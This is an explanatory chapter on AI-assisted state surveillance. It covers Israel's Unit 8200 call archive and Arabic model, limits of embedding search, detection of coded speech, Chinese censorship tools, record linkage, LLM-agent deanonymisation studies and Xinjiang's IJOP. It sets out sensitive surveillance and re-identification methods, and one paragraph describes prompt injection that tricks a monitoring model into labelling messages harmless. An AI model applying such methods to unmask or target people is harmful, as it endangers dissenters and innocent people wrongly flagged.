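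Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, could once store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander from 2021, wanted to store far more. His response to a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, was "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him. Late in 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit began moving its recordings to a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

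The system began operating in 2022 and lets officers play back the calls, according to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*. It is used to monitor the West Bank and Gaza, which have about 3 million and 2.3 million people, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the system collects millions of mobile calls a day. A million an hour was Unit 8200's ambition, and would amount to about 4.5 calls a day per inhabitant if sustained day and night.

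By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The reporters calculate that this is enough storage for about 200 million hours of audio. But other army units also bought storage from Microsoft, and no outsider has established how much of the data consisted of calls.

The army has software to transcribe and translate this material. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites an Israeli intelligence officer who used Azure to search large collections of text for terms and patterns, including passages where people gave each other directions. It also cites internal company data that showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

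Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the archive had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza and often served as the basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse, and that almost nobody there was "clean". The software does not need high recall for that purpose, since one compromising remark in years of calls is enough.

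The archive did not prevent the surprise attack of 7 October, although the system had been running since the previous year. This is only weak evidence against the software, because enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew only after the attack, and the planners may have avoided using phones.

### The Arabic language model

Unit 8200 also set out to build a language model that understood everyday Palestinian speech. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer on the project, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of books and news. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit therefore trained its own model on 100 billion words of Arabic, including millions of intercepted conversations. Even a call asking someone to come out of a school was useful, because so little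 spoken Arabic is available online. The Jerusalem Post reports that the training covered Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects.

The model was meant to let officers ask questions about particular people. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and when the investigation appeared in March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started using it. Smaller models were already translating calls into Hebrew and picking out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders who knew no Arabic could then choose suspects without waiting for the unit's linguists. One source described a division commander who wanted 100 arrests a month.

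No error rate for any of these systems is public, so the evidence of mistakes comes from people who used them. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues about targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but an officer has to take an extra step to hear the original call. Mednick and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's Whisper can invent violent remarks, though the records they saw did not show which OpenAI models the army used.

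The Israeli army has said that its AI tools made intelligence more accurate and produced targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It gave +972 Magazine a similar assurance about the Arabic model but did not answer specific questions. Sources in Israeli intelligence told the magazine that in the West Bank the number of arrests mattered more than the models' accuracy. A vague suspicion could be enough to hold someone for six months without trial, so a mistranslated joke might get someone detained just as a real threat would.

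### How Microsoft and the army responded

Microsoft first said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. In 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed these findings and stated that the company still supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. To respect customers' privacy, Microsoft never examined the stored files, so its inquiry could not establish what they contained.

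The army's account is hard to reconcile with this. It first said only that its contracts with companies were lawful and supervised, then denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. The unit may already have been moving the archive by then. The Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, said it transferred the data in early August 2025 and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to The Guardian's questions about the transfer.

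The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) describes court filings in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, had collected 50 recordings from his two telephone lines and given six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative said that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services that held them. A state that keeps its archive on rented servers can evidently lose access to part of it, though a larger state could avoid this by owning the servers.

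### Which speech a state can search

A state can now search clear telephone calls and voice messages in the major languages if it can obtain the audio. At a 10% error rate, the software will catch most keywords even if the caller says them only once, and a language model can follow the conversation. Department 26 never had enough listeners to do this work. Broadcasts and speeches are even easier to search than calls.

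Israel's model and the earlier British tests both suggest that a state can make calls in a dialect or a small language searchable if it has enough of them to train on and will pay for a few hundred hours of careful transcription. An off-the-shelf recogniser may still miss most of the words. That is a bigger problem for a poor police force, or for one monitoring foreigners, than for a rich state monitoring a large minority at home.

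Transcripts from bugged rooms remain much less reliable. Software can often identify the subject of a conversation across a quiet room, but with one distant microphone and several people talking, it will regularly fail to identify who said what and whether they agreed. Better models will recover some of this information, but they cannot restore words that the microphone didn't pick up clearly enough to tell apart. A running tap can therefore still spoil a recording, as it did for the Stasi.

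## Finding what matters in messages and documents

Once software has turned calls into text, a state can search the transcripts together with intercepted messages, emails and files. Intelligence agencies have long searched by selector and by keyword. A selector, such as a username or an internet address, identifies a person or device, and the software returns whatever that person or device sent or received. A keyword is a word or phrase, and the software returns every text that contains it.

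An officer can use a selector only after deciding whom to watch. A keyword search can cover everybody's messages, but it returns innocent messages that contain the word and misses relevant ones that use different wording. Suppose that 200 messages in a million concern plans for a strike, and 120 of these use the word "strike". Another 3,000 use it about football, lightning or a dispute abroad. A search for the word then has a recall of 60% and a precision of 4%. Adding "picket" to the list would find a few more plans, but it would also return messages about picket fences.

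People who know about a filter can also avoid its words on purpose. Internet users in China have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. Chinese makes this especially easy because so many characters sound alike. Users have written "river crab" (héxiè), for example, because it sounds like "harmony" (héxié), an official euphemism for censorship. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He et al., 2025) collects insults that users of the Chinese platform RedNote disguised with similar-sounding words. One post reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud it sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". A filter that looks for the insult would miss this post, and adding "building" to the filter would flag many harmless posts about property.

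### More intercepts than analysts could read

Even when agencies knew whom to watch, they collected more than their staff could read. The Intercept (2016) published a British draft report, leaked by Snowden, on the domestic intelligence agency MI5. The report, from February 2010, warned that MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might therefore miss life-saving intelligence in its own records.

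A British programme called PRESTON intercepted the calls, messages and internet data of people named in warrants. In one six-month period it collected more than 5 million communications. Analysts viewed roughly 800 a day, which left 97% unviewed. That percentage does not show how much intelligence they missed, since many of the intercepts may have been worthless. But these people were already suspects, and a system that monitored the whole population would have left an even larger share unviewed.

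The NSA had the same problem. The Intercept's *NSA Officials Privately Criticize "Collect It All" Surveillance* (2015) describes about a dozen internal documents. In one, an analyst complained that "we are drowning in information", but according to some of the others, the agency was adjusting well. The American intelligence budget for 2013 included $48.6 million for projects on coping with information overload.

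A GCHQ slideshow explained why longer lists of leads did not help. An analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow that one up. Three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". The longer list contains ten times as many interesting leads, but its precision (the share of leads that are interesting) is 3% instead of 33%.

### Searching by meaning

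An embedding search can find a message that doesn't contain the expected word, so a question about plans to stop work may return "Nobody clocks in on Monday". As in video search, the software stores the embeddings in an index beforehand.

This search is fast because the software does most of the computation before anyone enters a query. But it has to reduce each message to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, without knowing what the query will be. If a long letter about a wedding mentions a cousin's escape route in one clause, the letter's embedding will mostly reflect the wedding.

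Search systems therefore often add a second stage, in which a language model reads the closest 100 or 1,000 messages together with the question and rejects those that do not fit. But the model can't recover a message that the index failed to return. If the index finds 80% of the relevant messages and the model accepts 95% of those, the system's recall is 76%.

### What one embedding per message cannot represent

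An index with one embedding per message also has a mathematical limit on which messages it can retrieve together. As a small example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and all are scaled to the same length, so that every message is a point on a circle. Four messages, A, B, C and D, lie around the circle in that order. Wherever the question falls on the circle, the two nearest messages are neighbours. The officer can retrieve A with B or B with C, but no question retrieves just A and C, even if they are the only two that mention a certain warehouse.

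Longer embeddings allow more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a bound on how many. Let n be the number of messages, k the number that a search should return, and d the length of each embedding. Suppose that the lowest-scoring right message must beat the highest-scoring wrong one by at least 2γ. If there is a question that retrieves each possible set of k messages, then

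C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k messages. The proof rests on geometry. Two questions that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere.

If the scores of wanted and unwanted messages must differ by at least 0.2, a search system needs embeddings of at least 521 numbers to be able to retrieve any possible set of 100 messages from 10 million. For sets of 1,000, it needs at least 4,257 numbers, slightly more than the largest embeddings commonly used in research. Without a required gap, about twice as many numbers as there are messages in the set would be enough in principle, but the software would have to distinguish almost identical scores.

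In practice the requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues let a computer place the points freely, without having to represent any language. It still needed more than 18 numbers to make every pair among 100 documents retrievable, although the formula requires only four. They extrapolate that 4,096 numbers would be enough for all pairs among 250 million documents. Russia's Max carries more than seven times that many messages in a day. Their experiments used at most 45 numbers, so this is a very long extrapolation. An officer will also never ask for most of these pairs, and the theorem does not show which useful searches will fail.

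### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues therefore built LIMIT, a test made of simple sentences. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two descriptions are correct. The correct answers all come from the same 46 descriptions, and the questions cover almost every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46.

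| Method | Share of correct descriptions in the first 100 of 50,000 | Share in the first 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with one embedding per text | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Model with several embeddings per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Keyword ranking | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading every description | – | 100% |

Keyword ranking did well because the questions and descriptions used the same words. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small test fell by nearly 90%, and most of the single-embedding models overtook it. Gemini, which had no index, received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly.

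The theorem probably does not explain most of these failures. In Weller and colleagues' experiments, 12 numbers were enough to place the 46 descriptions correctly, while the models that failed used up to 4,096. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also points out that the theory does not show LIMIT needs large embeddings.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested another explanation. They kept the stored embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal embeddings would have found at least 95% of the right documents, but the embeddings real models produced rarely found more than half. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, one large model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for the rest. The stored embeddings usually contained enough information,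 but the models failed to turn the questions into the right embeddings.

Better training may fix some of this, but Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task on which a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps. Keeping several embeddings per text avoids much of the problem. One such model compares each word of the question with the closest word in the text, so a single clause in a long letter can still match. After similar training, it found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions. But *NeoMME* (2026) notes that storage grows with the length of the text and scoring is slower. A state can also run keyword and embedding searches and pass both sets of results to a reader.

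### When a model reads every message

A state with enough computing power could skip the index and have a language model read everything. The model can then interpret each message using the rest of the conversation. "Same place as last time, and bring your brother's tools" means little alone, but last month's messages may show whether the people involved are mending a roof or cutting a fence. If someone writes "another triumph for our energy minister" during a power cut, a model given news of the outage can recognise the sarcasm.

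AI can also combine information from many messages. An officer could ask what a certain teacher thinks of the war and whether her opinion has changed since her son was called up. Finding a single message can't answer these questions, because the evidence may be spread over two years of remarks about trains, prices and funerals.

The officer can also ask about something nobody foresaw, but as with old footage, the state must have kept the originals and must process them again.

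### How well models read coded language

A model can read a message and still miss its meaning. Guo and colleagues gave several models 500 of the RedNote posts, half of them offensive. GPT-4o, released in 2024, found only 43.6% of the offensive posts, though 94.8% of the posts it flagged were offensive. Its recall fell to 37.2% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. In the sheltered building example, it analysed the sentence literally and concluded that it was harmless. Recall rose to 50% when the researchers also supplied the characters' pronunciation in Latin letters.

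Newer models have done better on a different kind of disguise. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studied Google Maps reviews in which Chinese speakers had hidden complaints. One code was "newspaper eat", which in Chinese sounds like "not tasty" spoken quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% of the reviews it flagged were coded.

That precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately gathered coded reviews until they made up about 12% of the collection. In a plain sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, only 19 were coded, or 0.35%. Gemini's results imply a false positive rate of about 6%, which would give a precision of about 5% if only 0.35% of reviews were coded. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the collection also included many innocent reviews that resembled coded ones.

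Censors can also decode disguised words directly. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) matched posts against a list of offensive words and a map of characters that sound alike. This recovered disguised insults much better than earlier methods, without any new training. Public codes are vulnerable to this approach because strangers have to be able to read them, which means the police can learn them too.

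Two friends who agree in person to call their printing press "the cake" are much safer. Their messages contain no clue to the code unless they slip and mention something that doesn't fit a cake, such as its need for more ink.

### Error rates in different languages

Most published tests of political text use speeches or public posts, which are easier to collect than private messages. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models sort parliamentary speeches into 22 policy topics and judge whether sentences are positive, negative or neutral. It measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Eight models scored 2 to 7 points lower on tone in Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian than in English, and 3 to 10 points lower on topic. GPT-5 scored 2 points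 lower on tone and 5 points lower on topic.

These losses are small compared with those of speech recognisers on spoken dialects. A small classifier trained specifically for the topics was also among the most accurate systems. It took 0.02 seconds per speech, compared with 5.5 seconds for GPT-5, so a state could use it as the first filter.

Results for hate speech vary more across languages. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several freely available ones did poorly in Tamil and Tagalog. Training on local social media posts improved results in those two languages but worsened them in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a system using Claude beat one using a much smaller Llama model in English and French but was hardly better in Greek. A state whose people speak a less widely spoken language may therefore have to test and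 train its own model, as Israel did for Palestinian Arabic.

None of these tests measures disloyalty. The nearest equivalent is stance, meaning whether a writer favours or opposes someone. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) compared a model's judgements with those of human annotators on news about the war in Ukraine. Agreement was 0.643 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper describes this as good enough for studying trends but suggests human review when the stakes are high.

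Human annotators also often disagree about such texts. If two careful readers disagree about whether a sentence attacks the president, even a better model's label will contradict at least one of theirs.

### Documented use in censorship and monitoring

A leaked Chinese dataset shows what kinds of speech a state may use a language model to find. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, from March 2025, reports that the dataset contained 133,000 examples for a model designed to flag content the government considers sensitive. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt Communist Party member and a plea for help against police extorting entrepreneurs. To catch many such posts, a list of banned words would also have to flag a great many harmless ones.

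According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset divides content into 38 categories, from culture and sport to controversial political subjects. Some analysts think such a system is taking over work that required thousands of human censors. But nobody has established where the dataset came from, and neither report gives an error rate.

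*Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a monitoring tool and write sales pitches for it. The tool itself ran on other companies' models, including one from Meta's Llama family, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Accounts Misusing ChatGPT for Surveillance and Influence Campaigns* (2025). GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the tool's makers claimed it sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West.

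OpenAI reported a similar case in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that a user, supposedly working for a government client, had asked ChatGPT for help with plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political, ethnic or religious content chosen by its operator. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used the probe. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that another account had drafted a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and compare them with police records. Sales pitches are good evidence of what customers want to buy, but they do little to show that the product works.

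Western agencies disclose little more. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. The campaign group thinks the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It also cites reports that the US government used AI in 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts in a programme called "Catch and Revoke".

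New Zealand's intelligence inspector, who could examine classified systems, found that the country's two agencies used AI more cautiously. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) reports that they used it for tasks such as sorting large collections of data for human analysts. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. This is reassuring about New Zealand, but an authoritarian state could use the same sorting software without the human check.

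### Whether search is still the limit

For a known subject in a major written language, software can now do most of the reading that MI5 lacked the staff to do. The number of alerts remains a problem. If a model read the 1.9 billion messages sent on Max each day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 1.9 million false alerts. An NSA columnist doubted that technology would relieve analysts, writing that more computing power had often given them more to handle. Language models can do better than the tools the columnist knew because they can check and rank the alerts, but a second reading will not remove a false alert if the message looks like a threat.

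Some messages read like threats, but their wording does not show whether the writer is serious. After a tax rise, a thousand men may write that they would like to see the governor hanged, and perhaps one of them means it. A model can search their other messages for signs of a plan or a weapon, but if it finds neither, it may have no way to tell that man from the rest. Sometimes there is no settled intention to find, as when a student has not yet decided whether to join a march.

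Models also report things that are not there. In Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' tests, one small model assigned 8% of news articles to categories that did not exist, though the rate was below 1% for most of the other models. Simple software can catch an invented category by comparing it with the list of allowed categories. A state can also make the model quote the words behind each alert and automatically check that they appear in the message. This catches invented quotations, but the model can still misinterpret real ones. For example, it might quote "bring the flags" from a message about a football match and report a plan for a demonstration. An officer can check that in a minute, but a summary of someone's opinions over five years is much harder to check.

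People can write text to mislead the model. A language model receives the officer's instructions and the intercepted message as one stream of text, so a sender can add a line telling it to classify the message as harmless. Engineers call this prompt injection. Current models resist many such attempts, and a separate filter can look for them and flag the sender. A malicious neighbour can also mislead the model by sending someone incriminating messages to get them into trouble.

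A crowd can disrupt a search more than a clever individual can. If 1,000 organisers use certain phrases and 99,000 sympathisers copy them, only 1% of the people found by searching for those phrases will be organisers. A democratic police force would have to start again, but a totalitarian one may want the names of the sympathisers almost as much as those of the organisers.

Finally, officials have to tell the model what to look for. The Stasi could ask its informers to report "anything endangering the state" because an officer could discuss each doubtful case with them. A model given the same instruction will classify doubtful cases on its own, and a small change in wording may change the results for millions of messages. In *Explain the Flag*, even the measured accuracy of a hate speech detector depended on how the researchers counted borderline texts. Officials could instead give the model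 thousands of labelled examples, as the leaked Chinese dataset suggests. The model will then copy earlier judgements, including the mistaken ones, and may overlook a new kind of dissent that doesn't resemble the examples.

Language models make it easier to start a search with a vague question. An officer can ask what people in a mining town have started complaining about this month, read twenty examples and write a narrower instruction. But the officer still has to decide whether a joke about the bread queue is hostile. If a colleague would have decided differently, a more accurate model will only apply the first officer's opinion more consistently.

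## Linking records to one person

A search of messages may turn up a plan for a strike, but the sender may have used a borrowed phone or an account with an invented name. The police need to know who sent the message before they can act. They can also learn much more about the sender by linking the message to other records. In the earlier example of the union organiser, the police could not tell from call records who rang about a strike and who rang about a flat. Location data might show that 28 of the callers spent the next evening at the same address, while most of the others went to see the flat.

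Joining facts also narrows the search for an unknown author. Suppose that an anonymous critic in a city of a million people mentions working nights, having twins and supporting a distant football club. If 5% of residents work nights, 2% have twins and 1% support the club, and these things are unrelated, then

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10

people fit all three descriptions. Each fact alone fits at least 10,000 people. If the critic has also described a car crash, location data may show that only one of the ten was near it.

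### How computers match records

If every database uses the same identity number for each person, software can join them with a simple look-up. Without one, it has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which are often wrong or out of date. A clerk may misspell a name, and a name such as Mohammed has many correct spellings in the Latin alphabet. One database may store 3 April as 03/04 and another as 04/03. A father may hold the contract for a phone that his daughter uses. An account with an invented name may contain nothing to compare.

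The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method for imperfect records in 1969. Each detail on which two records agree raises the odds that they belong to the same person:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if same person ÷ chance of agreement if different people)

Suppose the police are looking for the holder of a phone contract in a register of a million residents. Before they compare any details, the odds that a particular resident is the holder are one to a million. Birth dates agree in 96% of pairs of records that belong to the same person and in one in 25,000 pairs that don't, so a matching date multiplies the odds by 24,000. Surnames agree in 90% of pairs that belong to the same person. If one resident in 500 has this surname, a match multiplies the odds by another 450, bringing them to 10.8 to 1, a probability of about 92%. But if one resident in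 50 has it, the probability is only 52%.

The calculation also assumes that the details are independent. Twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address, so software can give a very high score to the wrong twin.

### How one wrong link spreads

A missed link leaves one person's records split between two incomplete profiles, but a false link is more dangerous for that person because it adds a stranger's conduct to their profile.

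Say a state builds each profile by adding a phone, a bank account, a car, an employer and a messaging account, and each of these five joins is correct 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of profiles without a mistake is

0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4%,

so about 10% contain at least one wrong record. In a country with 10 million adults, that is roughly 960,000 people. If the errors always fell on the same people, perhaps those with common names, only 2% of profiles would be wrong, but each of those would contain five wrong records.

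One wrong record in a profile often leads to others. If the system links a stranger's phone number to someone's profile, it also adds the stranger's calls and movements. Software can catch some of these mistakes by looking for contradictions, such as a phone in one city while its supposed owner pays by card in another. It is much less likely to catch a mix-up between two brothers who live in the same house.

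### From a unique pattern to a name

Records without names can still single people out. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex is unique for 87% of Americans. People under 80 have about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. In a postcode with 8,000 residents, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

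(1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 87%.

The share of people whose birth date and sex match no one else's in their postcode falls as the population grows, to about 60% in a postcode of 30,000. Philippe Golle's 2006 recalculation from census data put the share for the whole United States at about 63%.

Movements are even more distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users, according to *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026). Later research on data covering a whole country put the figure at up to 93%.

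However, a unique pattern does not supply a name. In 2007 a researcher, Krumm, used software to estimate where 172 drivers lived from two weeks of GPS data, then looked up the addresses in an online telephone directory. He correctly named only about 5% of the drivers, because the software often got the address wrong and the directory was incomplete.

Thees and colleagues gave a similar task to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and use other tools over many steps without human help. They simulated phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agent assumed that each person lived where their phone was at night and worked where it was during working days. It found the addresses of both places, checked a public register to see whether the home was a single house or a block of flats, and then searched directories, company websites and social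 media for a resident who matched both addresses.

The researchers judged that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the volunteers. The agent named 18 of them correctly and one other person wrongly. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. The agent did best with people listed in a public residential register. Its design made it cautious about blocks of flats, where many people share the same coordinates. A state with its own population and tax registers could solve much of that problem by checking which resident of the block works at the second address.

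### Finding the person behind an account

Text is harder to link than locations because the useful facts are scattered through it. Earlier methods of deanonymisation (finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account or record) needed data in columns. In the best-known case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix film ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb.

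Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used language models to link ordinary posts to one person in four steps (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and lists revealing facts, such as their job, city and interests.
2. Search: software turns the list into an embedding and finds the candidates with the most similar ones.
3. Reason: a model compares these candidates with the account and chooses one or none. In most of the tests, a stronger model then checked the choice.
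4. Calibrate: a model scores or ranks the matches by how likely they are to be correct, and the software reports only those above a threshold.

For example, an account's posts might show that its owner moved from Leeds to Oslo, works in wind power and keeps bees. The search might return several engineers in Oslo, and the model would choose the one who had studied in Leeds.

In the largest test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They also split each of a set of Reddit users into two artificial accounts and tried to match the two. In one test, one account held the user's posts in a general film forum and the other held their posts in specialist film forums. In another, one held older posts and the other held newer ones, with a one-year gap between them.

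| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, older to newer posts | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

On the LinkedIn task, embeddings alone reached only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having models compare the closest candidates. The film test was much harder because the method could use only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

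Lermen and colleagues also let an agent search the open web without a list of candidates. They gave it profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names, usernames and personal links removed. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision, and declined to name nearly all the others. Each profile cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues think a human investigator could take hours to do the same work.

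### Why most accounts are harder to identify

The researchers could check these answers only because the Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably easier to identify than most, since they had little reason to hide their employer or home town. The researchers expect the method to identify fewer ordinary users, but see no reason for it to make more wrong guesses about them. That is plausible for people who write less about themselves, but less plausible for people who plant false details.

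A newer test found a similar gap between easy and ordinary cases. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about people who had disclosed their identities on Reddit. The five best systems named the right person in 47–48% of them. But when Wen and Li searched for the participants in 1,250 real anonymised interviews about work, they verified only 43 matches (3.4%). They used a smaller model for the real interviews, which may explain part of the difference.

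Matching gets harder as candidates are added, but only gradually. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. As with a face search, a state could often use location or employment records to narrow the list of candidates first.

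The method faces a more serious difficulty if most accounts have no match in the database, perhaps because their owners live abroad. Let π be the share of accounts that do have a match. The software matches a share t of these correctly and a share w to the wrong person. It also makes a guess for a share g of the accounts that have no match. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)g).

Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires g, the rate of wrong guesses on accounts without a match, to be no higher than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the software made no wrong guesses in that test, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and precision would then be only about 1.5%. A state that ran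 the software on every critical account could therefore accuse many more people wrongly than correctly.

Wrong guesses can also be convincing. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but a model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. The models' own confidence scores help to filter out these errors. In six of the systems, 18–45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high-confidence.

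Removing names from a text gives little protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one system had identified the speaker. At least one system still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

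Two of the five best systems used models with downloadable weights. A state could run these on its own computers, where no AI company could refuse the request or close the account. But it often has the easier option of ordering a platform to hand over the phone number behind an account. If everyone must register their phone with an identity card, that number identifies the account holder without any analysis of the posts. Deanonymisation is more useful against people who write on foreign platforms.

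### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

China polices Xinjiang, a region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The platform shows how much a state can do with shared identity numbers and simple rules. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use with IJOP and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The resulting 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the app in detail but gives only a partial view of the central system.

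The platform receives data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also uses records of electricity consumption, fuel purchases and probably parcels. Officials add personal details during home visits, including height, blood type, religious practice, bank accounts and relatives. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number, which avoids most of the difficulty of matching names.

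Much of the software then applies simple "if a, then b" rules.

| Records the platform compares | What it flags |
|---|---|
| A car's registration and the identity card swiped at the petrol station | Someone other than the owner buying fuel |
| A phone's registration and its apparent user | Someone using another person's phone |
| Earlier and recent sightings of a phone, card or car | One that has gone "off-grid" |
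| A household's electricity use and a normal level | Unusually high use |
| Departure records and the current date | Someone abroad "for too long" |

The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people as needing special attention. According to Human Rights Watch, these types include people who have stopped using a smartphone, who seldom use their front door or who have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

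Each alert became an "investigative mission" for a local official. If a household had used too much electricity, the official visited and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farm work. The official then decided whether the police should investigate further. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes regularly since 2014, and the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks. The platform therefore automated the choice of whom to visit, but officials still did much of the investigating.

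Bulletins leaked to journalists, part of ICIJ's *China Cables*, show the kind of lists the Integrated Joint Operation Platform produced. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. The committee's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had acquired foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. A short database query can produce either list.

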